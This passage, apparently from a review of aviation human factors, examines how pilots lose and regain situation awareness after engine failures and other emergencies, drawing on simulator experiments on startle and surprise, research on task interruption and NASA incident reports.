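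A test for irrelevant awareness is whether the information would become useful again if the emergency ended. If the failed engine restarted and the crew continued to Rome, they could use their fuel figure for Rome again. Nothing is wrong with the figure, but even an updated one would not help them choose between Munich and Verona. They need to ask a new question, such as what would limit a landing on one engine. To answer that, they would need the crosswind they already know about and other information they have yet to look up. In a diversion experiment by Zhang, Feger and colleagues, described in a later section, an engine failure left pilots with outdated awareness and an airport closure left them with irrelevant awareness.

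### Mistaken awareness

Pew's example of a mistaken explanation is the crash of a Northwest Airlines flight at Detroit in the late 1980s. A call from air traffic control interrupted the crew's checklist before they had verified the flaps, the wing surfaces that give extra lift at low speed. A runway change and confusion over the taxiway then distracted them, and they took off without setting the flaps. They had also received an alert for windshear, a sudden change of wind that can reduce an aircraft's lift. When the aircraft failed to climb properly, they responded as though windshear were the cause. Pew finds the mistake understandable because the crew already had windshear in mind and it produces similar symptoms. With proper handling, the aircraft could have flown even with its flaps in the wrong position.

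Jones and Endsley (2000), in *Overcoming representational errors in complex environments*, call this a representational error, in which people misinterpret information because of their current mental model. They consider this kind of error particularly troublesome. Even if each new reading were accurate, the pilot would still fit it to the wrong explanation. The error is mainly at Level 2, but it can also affect Level 1, because pilots see what they expect to see, and Level 3, because a projection from a wrong explanation will usually be wrong.

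Mistaken and outdated beliefs are both false, but an outdated belief was once true. "We can stay at 28,000 feet" was true of the A320 until its engine failed, so it became outdated. "The generator has a fault of its own" was never true, so it was mistaken. The crew of Loganair flight 6780 pulled against the autopilot, apparently in the mistaken belief that it had disconnected.

The pilot's response to new facts is another clue. A crew with an outdated weather report will normally change its mind on hearing the latest one. A crew that blames an electrical fault may hear that the hydraulic pump has also stopped and conclude that it has two faults. It needs a better explanation, such as that the failed engine was driving both the generator and the pump. To reach that explanation, the crew may need somebody to suggest it, or a fact that the old explanation clearly cannot account for.

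### What the pilots never knew

An emergency can only damage awareness that the pilots had. If neither pilot ever looked up the runway length at Verona, the engine failure made that gap in their knowledge matter, but it did not make them forget the length or leave them with an outdated figure. The same goes for the Cali pilots, who apparently never had a picture of the terrain around them.

A researcher can distinguish awareness lost in the emergency from awareness the pilot already lacked by questioning the pilot before the failure. A pilot who cannot answer then either never had the awareness or lost it for reasons unrelated to the emergency. After a real flight, there are usually no earlier answers for comparison.

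One also has to decide what a pilot could reasonably have known. Pew distinguishes ideal awareness, which experts define at leisure or even after the event, from the part of it that a crew could actually have acquired with well-designed displays and ordinary human abilities. Endsley and Farley's group listed what ideal awareness would include by interviewing two airline pilots over many sessions about their goals and the information each goal required, then having six more pilots review the result. Because the list describes perfect awareness, and pilots routinely work with less, a crew that falls short of it has not necessarily lost awareness.

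The definition also excludes fixed knowledge, such as procedures, so a captain who cannot recall a step of the engine checklist has a training or memory problem but has not lost situation awareness.

If pilots never had a piece of information, a reminder cannot help. They have to look it up or be told, and if this happens after the failure, it takes up some of the few minutes they have for everything else.

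### Mixed cases

A plan usually contains several beliefs, and an emergency can damage them in different ways. Suppose the Munich crew agreed after take-off to return to Munich if an engine failed, but the weather report behind the plan has since expired. After the checklist, the captain still remembers the choice of airport, and where to land is still the right question, so only the weather needs updating. A reminder of the plan would not help and might do harm, because the captain would also recall the old weather, and it would seem current.

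If the captain has forgotten the plan as well, the crew needs a reminder and then an update. A reminder alone could be worse for the crew than complete forgetting, because pilots with no plan in mind would probably check the weather at each airport before choosing.

"Return to B" in the worked example combines outdated and irrelevant awareness. The 25-mile figure became outdated within a minute. Comparing the distances was irrelevant even at the moment the engine failed, because the crew needed to know how soon it could land, and from 20,000 feet it needed about 60 miles to reach either A or B. A screen that kept the distances up to date would have fixed only the first problem.

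The four-way division is hardest to apply when a crew receives information that would correct its understanding but does not use it. Endsley and Farley's group describe a DC-8 whose crew noticed a landing gear problem while preparing to land at Portland, Oregon, in December 1978. The crew circled to gain time. The captain became absorbed in the gear and did not recognize the danger as fuel ran low, despite indications from the rest of the crew. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing 10 people.

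The captain's belief that there was enough fuel was presumably true when the circling began, but it had become outdated. The crew was providing newer fuel numbers while the captain was working on a separate problem, the landing gear. The captain probably couldn't use those numbers until somebody asked plainly how many more minutes the aircraft could stay in the air.

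## Startle and surprise

Some of this damage may begin in the first seconds of an emergency, before the pilots have worked out what is wrong. If the A320's left engine fails with a bang, both pilots may flinch, and both will need a moment to realize that the routine climb is over. Pilots often use "startle" and "surprise" interchangeably for both reactions, but psychologists distinguish them because they have different causes and probably interfere with thinking in different ways.

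### Two reactions

Startle is a fast, involuntary stress reaction to a sudden, intense or threatening stimulus. It begins with a reflex, typically within a tenth of a second (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026, *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*). The eyes blink, the shoulders rise and the elbows bend. If the threat persists, the heart speeds up, blood pressure rises and the body releases the stress hormone cortisol.

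Surprise is the reaction to a mismatch between what a person expected and what they perceive. It can happen in silence, and even because an expected event did not occur, as when a pilot lowers the landing gear and a light that should come on stays dark.

A pilot flying at night near forecast thunderstorms may be startled by a lightning strike without being very surprised by it. A main flight display that silently goes blank surprises the pilot but is unlikely to startle them. An autopilot that suddenly disconnects can cause both reactions, as Inside Science points out. An engine failure may cause either or both, depending on whether it comes with a bang or only with a chime and falling readings.

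Chen wrote separate questionnaires for startle and surprise, with statements such as "It made me physically flinch" for startle and "I did not see it coming" for surprise. When 26 professional pilots filled them in after simulated events, their answers fitted two factors better than one. Still, the more surprising events were usually also the more startling ones.

Surprise seems to be much more common than startle. Rivera and colleagues searched reports made to NASA's confidential reporting scheme from 1994 to 2013 and found 902 cases of surprise and 134 of startle, according to *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise* (Kinney, 2018). In a survey that Chen cites, 200 airline pilots reported being surprised by the aircraft's automation about three times a year each. About 90 percent of the cases they described never put the aircraft into an undesired state.

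### Changing frames under stress

Pilots usually resolve a surprise within moments. *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) proposes a model to explain what happens when they don't. Landman also led one of the main experiments on the subject.

The model starts from the active frame, which is a person's current explanation of the situation. A frame may last for minutes, whereas a pilot's mental model of the A320 lasts for years. Over the Brenner, the pilots' frame is a normal climb towards Rome. They interpret each new reading within that frame, so they take a slight shudder, for example, to be turbulence. The frame also determines which actions seem sensible to them.

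The engine readings then fall and the nose starts to swing, neither of which fits a normal climb. The pilots are surprised, and they may have to reframe, which means replacing the old explanation with one that fits, such as a failed left engine. This can be quick if they have practised that failure often enough to recognize it. Otherwise they have to reason their way to a new frame, which takes effort and working memory. They may become confused, lose track of the situation, or settle on another wrong frame, such as an electrical fault, which leaves them with mistaken awareness.

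Meanwhile, the pilots are judging how much danger they are in, through a fast appraisal and a slow one. The fast appraisal is automatic and depends on how sudden and intense the stimulus is. In the slow one, they judge whether the threat is real and whether they can cope with it. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues explain in *Recovery from startle and surprise* (2025) that if pilots decide the threat is real, their stress continues or gets worse. A captain who recognizes a bang as a compressor surge can relax a little, but one who cannot explain it still has to find the cause and has reason to stay afraid.

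Kinney's review of earlier work found that stress impairs complex thinking more than simple movements and perception, so the fast appraisal should survive stress well, while the slow appraisal and the search for a new frame should suffer. Stress also draws attention towards whatever seems threatening and away from what the person was trying to do. In Endsley's terms, data-driven processing displaces goal-driven processing. A stressed pilot concentrates on the engine display, finds fewer of the facts that would suggest a better explanation, and becomes more stressed because the situation still makes no sense.

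The model would also explain how pilots could fail to think of a plan they had not completely forgotten. Suppose the A320 crew thought about returning to Munich while their frame was a normal climb. When they switch to the frame of a failed engine, they think of the actions they have practised with it, such as holding the aircraft straight and starting the checklist. Returning to Munich may not come to mind unless they had connected it with an engine failure beforehand. Landman's group did not test this inference from the model.

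Aviation researchers also use the perceptual cycle model, which the American psychologist Ulric Neisser published in 1976. Plant and Stanton used it to explain how the crew of a Boeing 737 shut down the wrong engine before crashing near Kegworth, England, in 1989.

In both accounts, expectations guide perception, but Neisser describes revision as continuous. This suits an engine that is slowly losing oil, where the captain updates their understanding of the flight with each glance at the gauge. Landman and colleagues deal with the case where a glance shows something that does not fit that understanding, and they add startle and stress. Neither account specifies how large a mismatch must be before a person reframes, so an experimenter can test only fairly broad predictions, such as that pilots will handle the same event worse when they do not expect it.

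### The same stall, expected and unexpected

*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, 2017) tested that prediction with 20 airline pilots in a moving simulator in the Netherlands. The pilots, who averaged about 7,000 flying hours, had to recover from an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose.

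Each pilot had a briefing on the recovery procedure and then practised on eight upsets, repeating the last one until they could push the nose down quickly and firmly enough. The experimenters had falsely told them that the second half of the session would be about illusions of movement.

Every pilot then met the same stall twice, once expecting it and once not, in an order that varied between pilots. The simulator produced a tailwind that cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, and moved the trim to raise the nose. Before the expected stall, the experimenters told the pilot that it would come on crossing a landmark. The unexpected stall came about five seconds before a landmark where the pilot was due to begin a climb for the supposed illusion test. The pilot was then looking down at a sickness scale beside the throttle levers, because the experimenters had just asked for a rating.

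| Part of the recovery | Pilots who did it, expected stall | Pilots who did it, unexpected stall |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Reduced the load on the wings enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the pitch trim | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

No pilot did more of the four when surprised than when warned. Six did the same number in both conditions, and five did three fewer when surprised. The pilots had practised the recovery only minutes earlier, so they are very unlikely to have forgotten it, but they seem to have had trouble applying it. One said afterwards that he had had a different mental image of the coming task and "had to switch", which comes close to describing reframing.

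But the pilots in the unexpected stall were also distracted and looking the wrong way. They took 4.1 seconds to make their first response, compared with 2.0 seconds when they expected the stall, and Landman warns that the distraction probably affected timings like these. It may also have affected the results in the table. One wing dropped during the stall, so a pilot who looked up two seconds late could have found the aircraft already banking and tried to level it before lowering the nose. Kinney similarly objects that the design cannot separate the effect of the unexpected event from that of the distraction. The pilots thought the distraction was realistic.

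The experiment provides little evidence about the effects of stress. On a scale of 0 to 10, the pilots' surprise rose from 1.4 in the expected stall to 8.4 in the unexpected one, and their startle rose from 1.2 to 4.3. Their anxiety rose only from 3.3 to 4.1, which could be due to chance, and their heart rate went up by about 14 beats a minute in both stalls. The results support the claim that surprise makes a practised procedure harder to use, but the experiment did not test whether stress makes reframing harder still. When surprised, the pilots lost about 1,700 feet, compared with 1,500 when warned, and none approached the aircraft's safety limits.

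### Where pilots look after an engine failure

Kinney ran a similar comparison at the University of Otago in New Zealand that included engine failures as well as stalls and used an eye-tracker. She tested university students she had just taught to fly the simulator, and then 22 general aviation pilots with 15 to 2,050 flight hours. They flew a simulated single-engine Cessna 172, so an engine failure meant gliding to whatever landing place they could find.

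The briefing sheet for one flight told the pilots that the engine would fail after about five minutes. On another flight, the engine failed without warning after about eight minutes, as they flew along Lake Wakatipu towards Queenstown. Every pilot survived the expected failure, but in the unexpected one, 10 of the 22 crashed or tried to land on the water. The pilots' heart rates averaged 98 beats a minute in the unexpected failure, 94 in the expected one and 89 on an uneventful flight.

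The large difference in crashes may partly reflect the terrain, because the two failures happened over different ground and a long lake among mountains has few places to land. Kinney's experiment cannot show how many pilots would have crashed over the lake if she had warned them.

Eye-tracking showed that the pilots looked at the flight instrument screen for 3.7 percent of the time after the unexpected failure, compared with 6.5 percent after the expected one. Kinney had expected them to look at it for longer after the unexpected failure, because they would need to diagnose the problem. They also spent less time looking at the airspeed indicator, 0.8 percent compared with 1.9 percent, although speed largely determines how far an aircraft can glide. She interprets these results as attentional tunnelling, in which a stressed person fixes on one thing and stops scanning the rest.

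Another explanation is that the pilots were searching the mountains for a field, which would be sensible. The pilots who crashed also looked at the instruments about as much as those who landed safely, 3.9 against 3.6 percent of the time, and their heart rates were no higher. Neither tunnelling nor a racing heart therefore distinguished the two groups, though with so few pilots in each, Kinney could have missed a moderate difference.

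In the stalls, by contrast, pilots looked at the instruments more when the event was unexpected, 3.2 percent of the time compared with 0.8 percent in a stall they had set up themselves as an exercise. Of the 13 pilots whose unexpected stalls Kinney analysed, five did not lower the nose and four wrongly reduced power. Pilots who have set up a stall know what is happening and hardly need to look inside, whereas after a sudden loss of speed they have to find out. An unexpected event can therefore make a pilot look at the instruments more or less, depending on what the pilot is trying to do.

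The students were a poor test of startle because their heart rates were already high on ordinary flights and hardly rose further. Still, more of them crashed after the unexpected engine failure than after the expected one. They also looked longer at the satellite navigation map in the unexpected events, apparently because they needed it to find their way, whereas Kinney had given them virtual hoops to fly through on the flights with expected events.

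### Startle, surprise and a listening task

Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the effects of startle and surprise separately. In their study, 26 professional pilots each flew eight short flights alone in a simulator of a light twin-propeller aircraft. Six of the flights contained an abnormal event.

During the flights, the pilots heard ten numbers through their headsets in the 28 seconds after each event began. They had to click a button once for an odd number and twice for an even one, but always put control of the aircraft first. Slow or wrong replies would indicate that they had little attention to spare. Afterwards they filled in Chen's questionnaires, each scored from 1 to 5. The last two columns of the table compare the pilots' replies in flight with their replies while parked on the runway.

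| Event | Startle | Surprise | Extra time per reply (seconds) | Fall in correct replies (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right engine fails in the climb | 2.8 | 4.0 | 0.46 | 30 |
| One flap fails to extend | 2.6 | 4.2 | 0.33 | 13 |
| Cargo slides towards the tail | 2.6 | 4.1 | 0.33 | 13 |
| False stall warning after a bird strike | 2.9 | 4.3 | 0.29 | 10 |
| Main flight display goes blank | 2.1 | 3.9 | 0.17 | 2 |
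| Lightning strike | 3.3 | 3.4 | 0.12 | 5 |
| Normal take-off | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.13 | 2 |
| Normal landing | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.09 | 2 |

Lightning startled the pilots most but slowed them no more than a normal take-off did. To isolate the effect of startle, the researchers compared pilots within the same event and accounted for some pilots being consistently slower than others. Each extra point of startle was associated with replies that were 49 milliseconds slower. Surprise had no significant effect on speed, and neither startle nor surprise significantly affected accuracy.

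Startle slowed replies in this sample, but only slightly. A pilot who scored 4 for startle would reply about a tenth of a second later than one who scored 2. The engine failure slowed replies by about a quarter of a second compared with a normal take-off, even after the researchers allowed for startle and surprise. Most of the burden apparently came from dealing with the failure. The events that slowed pilots most required them to correct the aircraft's path by hand, and the researchers could not separate the effect of hand-flying from that of the event.

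The result for surprise does not show that surprise is harmless, because this analysis compared pilots only within the same event and could not detect slowing caused by one event being more surprising than another. When Chen and colleagues compared whole events, replies were slower in the more surprising ones, though eight events are too few to rule out other explanations. They also suggest that their events may have been too easy to explain to require much reframing. A blank display, for example, is unexpected but quick to understand.

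Martin, Murray and colleagues (2016) tested startle in a Boeing 737 simulator in *A Flight Simulator Study of the Impairment Effects of Startle on Pilots*. They played a cargo fire bell and a loud bang just before pilots had to break off a landing in poor weather. The pilots also flew a second approach without the noise. The noise considerably impaired about a third of them. Kinney objects that nobody measured the pilots' bodily reactions, and that a fire bell with no fire may have confused or distracted them without startling them.

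Evidence on whether experience protects pilots is mixed. In the listening task, pilots with more flying hours slowed down less. Kinney found no significant differences in arousal, scanning or performance among students, private pilots and commercial pilots. Chen pooled the ratings of 89 airline pilots from four simulator studies and found that flying hours did not predict how stressed or startled they felt, although pilots who were generally more anxious reported more stress.

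These experimenters measured control movements, crashes, heart rates, eye movements or spare attention, but none asked the pilots what they knew about their flight, so the results bear on situation awareness only indirectly. Neither a perfect stall recovery nor a third-of-a-second delay in responding to a number shows whether a pilot knows how far away the nearest runway is. To find out, an experimenter could freeze the simulator half a minute after the event and ask the SAGAT questions described earlier.

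### How long the effects last

In laboratory experiments, how long a startle impairs performance depends on the task. According to Kinney's review, a startling noise disrupts simple reactions for one to three seconds. In tasks that need continuous control, people do worst in the first three seconds and recover over about the next ten. Thinking takes longer to recover. People were worse at mental subtraction for about 30 seconds, and after a recorded sonic boom they were worse at matching symbols for 17 to 31 seconds. Some estimates are as long as a minute.

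Most of these experiments date from the 1960s to the 1980s, and the participants knew that the noise could not hurt them, so the results may underestimate how long startle lasts in an aircraft that is actually damaged. Chen and colleagues found that pilots replied most slowly to the first number after an event. They soon recovered after the lightning strike and the blank display. After the engine failure, the flap fault and the cargo shift, they were still slow when the 28 seconds ended, but by then they were also busy flying the aircraft by hand.

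Surprise has no standard duration. It lasts until the pilot finds an explanation that fits, though a pilot who settles on a wrong explanation may also stop feeling surprised.

Handling an engine failure takes several minutes, so the first shock of startle should be over well before the crew chooses an airport. Startle alone is therefore unlikely to explain why a captain no longer thinks of Munich at the end of the checklist. It could still contribute if it makes the captain miss a message from the controller or fix on the wrong fault in the first half-minute. Stress could also contribute, because it could last as long as the danger does. None of these experimenters followed an airline crew through a whole checklist to its choice of where to divert, so none of them measured how much startle or stress matters by then.

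### Recovery routines

Pilots cannot stop themselves from being startled, but they may be able to recover faster. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) paid for a trial by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) and the airline KLM of a short routine in which pilots calm themselves, then observe the situation before trying to solve the problem. According to EASA's *Startle and Surprise Effect Management*, pilots who learned the routine gathered information and assessed the situation better after unexpected events in the simulator. Classroom and simulator coaching together worked significantly better than classroom coaching alone. The assessors used a list of behaviours, such as calling out facts before offering opinions, which is a closer measure of situation awareness than reaction times.

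A pilot in a simulator knows that something will go wrong and that an instructor is watching for the routine. Vlaskamp and colleagues therefore asked pilots about real flights. They surveyed a major European airline that in 2017 had introduced its own version, called the reset. It has five steps:

- The pilot announces a reset.
- The pilot presses back into the seat, so as not to fix on one cue.
- The pilot breathes in from the abdomen and out slowly.
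- The pilot tenses and relaxes the shoulders and arms.
- The pilot checks how the other pilot is doing.

The airline teaches its crews to do this reset once they are safe and the flight path is under control, but before they identify the failure. On the A320, the pilots would do it after the first officer has steadied the aircraft and before the captain decides which engine has stopped. They would then call out what they observe before drawing conclusions. The reset deals with stress and confusion, and crews use other routines, such as FOR-DEC, to choose an airport.

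Of about 3,500 pilots, 239 answered the survey. Of these, 217 had been startled or surprised in flight, and 85 of the 217 (39.2 percent) had used the reset. All but one of the 85 found it at least somewhat useful. The most common steps were checking on the colleague and breathing deeply, each used by about 70 percent, while only 22 percent had announced the reset.

Those figures probably make the method look better than it is. Pilots who like it had more reason to answer, instructors made up 35 percent of respondents but only about 20 percent of the airline's pilots, and two members of the research team work for the airline. Users also rated specific benefits lower than the method as a whole. They were most positive about its effect on stress, and roughly one in ten reported a negative effect on things such as decisions or situational awareness.

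The low rate of use is also hard to interpret. Of the 132 pilots who had not used the reset, 56 said they were unfamiliar with it, in some cases because the event happened before the airline introduced it. Another 22 said they had to act urgently.

Vlaskamp and colleagues describe a "startle paradox" in which pilots find a reset routine hardest to apply in the situations where it would help most. The survey supports the claim about difficulty better than the claim about usefulness. Pilots rated the reset easiest after a lightning strike and hardest in an upset, where the aircraft has departed from its normal attitude or speed, and 10 percent called it impossible there. But they also rated it less useful in an upset than after a lightning strike or an unexplained failure. The view that it would help most in an upset is the researchers' own judgement, based on how startling such events are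 and on incident reports of crews who rushed. The pilots were also rating imagined situations, which most had met only in the simulator, if at all.

A shorter routine might be easier to use. Landman and colleagues had earlier tested a four-step one called COOL, for calm down, observe, outline and lead. Pilots made better decisions with it in the simulator but found it somewhat complicated and distracting. In a later comparison, pilots rated the three-step ABC (aviate, breathe, check) as more useful. Vlaskamp and colleagues suggest cutting the reset to three steps and teaching pilots when to use it. In an upset, they would use it after recovering control, when a pause does little harm and they still have to work out what happened. Engineers are also developing an assistant called FOCUS to help pilots manage startle.

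## Handling the failure as an interruption

Startle fades within about a minute, and a crew may not be startled at all. Suppose the A320's engine stops quietly, and both pilots recognize the failure and calmly work through the checklist. They could still finish with only a vague idea of where Munich, Innsbruck and Verona are relative to the aircraft, because they spent several minutes handling the failure.

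Psychologists who study interruptions would treat keeping track of the flight as the primary task and dealing with the engine as the secondary one. *Task Interruptions*, a review chapter by Trafton and Monk, divides an interruption into stages. The interruption lag is the time between an alert and the person turning to the secondary task. The resumption lag follows the secondary task, while the person recalls what they were doing and decides what to do next. For the A320 crew, the alert is the chime, and the interruption lag is close to zero because somebody has to keep the nose straight. With the slow oil leak imagined earlier, the lag would be a quarter of an hour, long enough to choose an airport before shutting the engine down.

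### How a suspended goal fades

The most developed account of what happens in between is Altmann and Trafton's *Memory for goals* (2002). They define a goal as a mental representation of an intention, such as returning to Munich if something breaks. They treat goals as ordinary memories, which fade with disuse. Many psychologists had assumed instead that people keep goals in a stack, so that on finishing the top one they find the next underneath. Altmann and Trafton think this assumption was made for convenience and later came to be treated as a theory. If goals are ordinary memories, the facts a pilot remembers about the flight should fade in the same way as the pilot's intentions.

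Each memory has a level of activation, and a person who tries to think what to do next recalls whichever item is most active at that moment. Trafton and Monk give the equation, which comes from a general theory of cognition called ACT-R. If someone last used a memory t₁ seconds ago, and before that t₂ seconds ago, and so on, its activation is

m = ln(1/√t₁ + 1/√t₂ + … + 1/√tₙ)

For n uses spread evenly over T seconds, the sum comes to roughly 2n/√T. Activation therefore rises with use and falls with time.

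Suppose, with invented timings, that the captain thought about returning to Munich 60, 30 and 10 seconds before the chime and not afterwards. From the chime onwards, the captain thinks about the engine checklist every 20 seconds.

| Time since the chime | Activation of "return to Munich" | Activation of the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.47 | – |
| 1 minute | −1.15 | −0.67 |
| 3 minutes | −1.58 | 0.05 |
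| 6 minutes | −1.89 | 0.47 |

Nearly half of the loss over six minutes happens in the first minute. The equation has no term for stress, so it predicts that the captain's intention fades equally fast whether the captain is calm or frightened.

Interference is one of three constraints that Altmann and Trafton draw from this account. Old goals linger as mental clutter, and a goal directs behaviour only while it is more active than its strongest competitor. By the end of the first minute, the goal of reaching Munich is already less active than the goal of completing the checklist.

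People can also strengthen a goal by rehearsing it, which raises its activation, but this takes time, and a goal rehearsed too much will intrude later when it is no longer wanted. A captain who kept repeating "back to Munich" through the checklist would remember the plan, but might still follow it after the storm had arrived.

The last constraint is priming. A suspended goal will have decayed below the more recent ones, so a person needs a cue to retrieve it. The cue has to be present both when the person sets the goal aside, so that a link can form, and when they return to it. In the example, even if the captain happened to think of Munich ten seconds before the end of the checklist, its activation would rise only to −0.76, still well below the checklist's. The captain would need to see something already associated with Munich, perhaps its symbol on the navigation display. The pilots did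 not know an engine was about to fail, so any such link would have formed by accident.

Other psychologists trace the forgetting to what happens before the interruption. According to the theory of long-term working memory, experts can store large amounts of information quickly and retrieve it after an interruption, provided they had time to take it in. Trafton and Monk describe experiments by Oulasvirta and Saariluoma, who had people read texts and interrupted them with multiplication problems. Readers who had enough time on each sentence remembered the text as well as uninterrupted readers, while those who had to hurry remembered less.

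This theory fits Endsley's finding that pilots in a frozen simulator could still report on their situation after five or six minutes. The disagreement affects the remedy. If poor encoding is to blame, pilots could give each airport a few seconds of proper attention during normal flight. If decay is to blame, they need cues after the checklist. Both could easily be true of the same flight, since the captain may have studied Rome closely and only glanced at Verona.

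### Experiments on picking up the thread

Laboratory interruptions are mostly short. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, whose experiments Trafton and Monk summarize, interrupted people for between 3 and 58 seconds and measured how long they took to resume. This resumption lag grew with the length of the interruption, steeply among the short ones (3, 8 and 13 seconds) and slowly among the long ones (23, 38 and 58 seconds), roughly as the equation predicts. Some earlier researchers had found that length made no difference. Trafton and Monk reply that those researchers had mostly tested long interruptions, where the curve is flat, and had measured total time or errors instead of the lag. By that reasoning, although the aircraft flies twice as far during a six-minute checklist as during a three-minute one, the longer checklist should cause only a little more forgetting.

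*Measuring the after-effects of disruption on task performance* (2017), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, reports that interruptions of 30 seconds to 2 minutes made people worse at reading comprehension, visual search and a monitoring task meant to test situation awareness. In the monitoring task, the effect did not change linearly with the length of the interruption.

The content of the interruption also matters. In *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*, Hodgetts and Jones interrupted people partway through a planning puzzle. Participants took longer to recover their goal after longer or more complex interruptions. Hodgetts and Jones conclude that limits on processing may matter as much as the passage of time. An engine checklist is among the most absorbing secondary tasks, because the crew must confirm several items and avoid moving the wrong lever.

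Rehearsal and cues both help people resume an interrupted task. In an experiment by Trafton and colleagues, participants who had a moment before the interruption began used it to prepare and resumed faster. They rehearsed what they were about to do next more often than what they had just been doing. In a later experiment, a large red arrow pointing to the person's last action helped, but a cursor marking it was no better than no cue. Both benefits were strong in the first of three 20-minute sessions and much weaker by the last.

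### Returning to a flight that has moved on

In most of these experiments, the puzzle stays the same during the interruption, so a person who comes back to it only has to remember the plan. The A320 keeps flying, and St. John and Smallman point out in *Getting Back Up to Speed* that recovery in such tasks means detecting and absorbing whatever has changed. People are notoriously bad at detecting changes that happened while they were looking elsewhere. *On the Nature of Interruptions in Complex Dynamic Tasks*, a study of simulated air traffic control, likewise warns against assuming that results from basic laboratory tasks will hold where operators pursue several goals in a changing situation.

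Gartenberg and Trafton's group studied how people recover from interruptions in tasks that keep changing. In an early experiment, reported by Gartenberg, McCurry and Trafton in *Situation awareness reacquisition in a supervisory control task*, participants steered several unmanned aircraft towards their targets while avoiding hazards. In one condition, they also had to turn away from the other aircraft to complete a payload task each time one was ready for its mission. The researchers found patterns of eye fixations that marked when participants were rebuilding their awareness.

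Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues (2014) followed this with two experiments in *Situation Awareness Recovery*. In one, participants watched short videos of an operator doing a supervisory control task. The experimenters interrupted some participants, then tested everyone's awareness with a questionnaire. In the other, participants did the task themselves and were interrupted by a visual search in a different panel of the screen.

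People who were recovering took longer to resume. They looked at more objects, for less time each, and were more likely to return to objects they had already looked at. *Situation awareness recovery* explains this through memory for goals, proposing that people scan more to make up for memory decay and that an object they saw before the interruption primes the plan they had attached to it. That may be right, but participants who were simply checking whether the vehicles had moved would also have looked back at them. A pilot needs to recover both what was forgotten and what is out of date. Seeing Munich's symbol may bring back the plan, but the pilot also needs to notice that Munich is now 50 miles further away.

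A quick scan of the displays would give the A320 pilots their altitude, position and distances, but not Munich's current weather, which one of them has to request. It also would not show them that the flight to Rome is over. Unlike the laboratory participants, who went back to the task they had left, the crew comes back to a new one.

### What the checklist costs

A NASA group led by Barbara Burian, Immanuel Barshi and Key Dismukes studied how crews cope with emergencies and abnormal events on real flights. For *Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, Burian and Barshi (2003) searched NASA's confidential reporting scheme from January 1999 to July 2000 and found slightly over 250 reports. They reviewed the 107 relevant ones with a team of researchers and airline pilots. In *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, Burian, Barshi and Dismukes (2005) sorted these reports. A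 "textbook" event generally involves a single malfunction, is often practised in the simulator, and has a good checklist.

| | Textbook | Not textbook | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handled well | 19 | 6 | 25 |
| Not handled well | 3 | 79 | 82 |
| Total | 22 | 85 | 107 |

Only about a fifth of the events resembled the ones crews train for. Crews handled 86 percent of the events in that group well, compared with 7 percent of the rest.

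Burian and colleagues warn that these figures are not rates for aviation as a whole, because people tend to file such reports when something has gone wrong. The contrast also comes partly from how the events were classified. An event counted as badly handled if there was a problem with the crew's response, with other people's, or with the materials the crew had to use, and an event without a good checklist could not count as textbook. The safest conclusion is that crews who wrote to NASA had often met something their training did not cover.

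The engine failure over the Brenner would be a textbook event. One pilot in the reports said that a first engine shutdown in 20 years felt like the thousandth. A well-practised crew finishes its checklist faster, which shortens the interruption.

In several reports, handling a failure distracted pilots from the rest of the flight. In one, a first officer trying to help a captain who was struggling with a hydraulic checklist missed an instruction to cross a point at 11,000 feet. In another, both pilots were absorbed in flying by hand, which they seldom did, while they tried to restore their electronic displays. They were still at 33,000 feet about 30 miles from Stewart airport in New York State. By the rule of three miles per thousand feet, they would have needed about 100 miles to descend. The workload can be far greater. The crew of a Boeing 737 that lost a large section of its fuselage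 in 1988 estimated that they had done all or much of 17 checklists in the 13 minutes to landing, mostly from memory.

How much attention a checklist takes depends on its design. Pilots lose their place when a controller calls or when one checklist refers them to another. Electronic checklists that track completed items, like the A320's, reduce this problem. A short checklist leaves more attention for flying, but Burian and colleagues note that crews under pressure forget a failure's later effects, such as weak brakes after a hydraulic fault, so designers have reason to add reminders.

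Finishing the checklist can also mislead pilots. Many of those in the reports seemed to fall into what Burian and Barshi call a "this flight is normal again" mindset. They dealt with the failed system but did not consider what the failure meant for the whole flight. One crew lost a hydraulic system in cruise, completed the procedure, consulted the airline and carried on to its destination. Such a crew resumes the interrupted task as though nothing had changed. If the crew should be diverting, its picture of the original flight is irrelevant awareness.

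### From monitoring to deciding

Man4Gen, a European research project that finished in 2015, started from the observation that airline pilots spend most of a flight supervising reliable automation and sometimes struggle when they suddenly have to make decisions and fly by hand. Its researchers interviewed 23 pilots and ran two sets of simulator experiments. *Final report of research methods and results* (Rankin, Ekström and colleagues, 2015) describes the interviews and the experiments.

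The second experiment closely resembles the Munich flight. Crews first saw a high oil temperature in engine 2. Lightning then struck the aircraft, disconnected the automatic thrust and left a fault on the thrust lever of engine 1. Bad weather was approaching Amsterdam, the crews' home base. The researchers analysed nine crews, four of which landed at Brussels and five at Amsterdam. They coded what each crew did in the first five minutes after abandoning the planned flight and in the last five minutes before choosing an airport.

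The Amsterdam crews spent 48.1 percent of that time on actions, against 23.5 percent for the Brussels crews, who spent more of it planning. Some Amsterdam crews became stuck on short-term matters, such as the engines and the descent, and discussed where to land only when they were nearly there. Others chose Amsterdam quickly after checking the weather only there. Most of the Amsterdam crews were then surprised by the weather on arrival. The Brussels crews had gathered information about airports early and took less time overall to decide.

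The sample was small, and the scenario's designers had put the bad weather at Amsterdam, so the crews that looked further were bound to come out better. The study also grouped crews by expert scores for anticipation, which is close to what the planning measure captures. The details are still informative because the Amsterdam crews seem to have kept handling the failure when the next question was already due, and their difficulty was mostly not one of memory.

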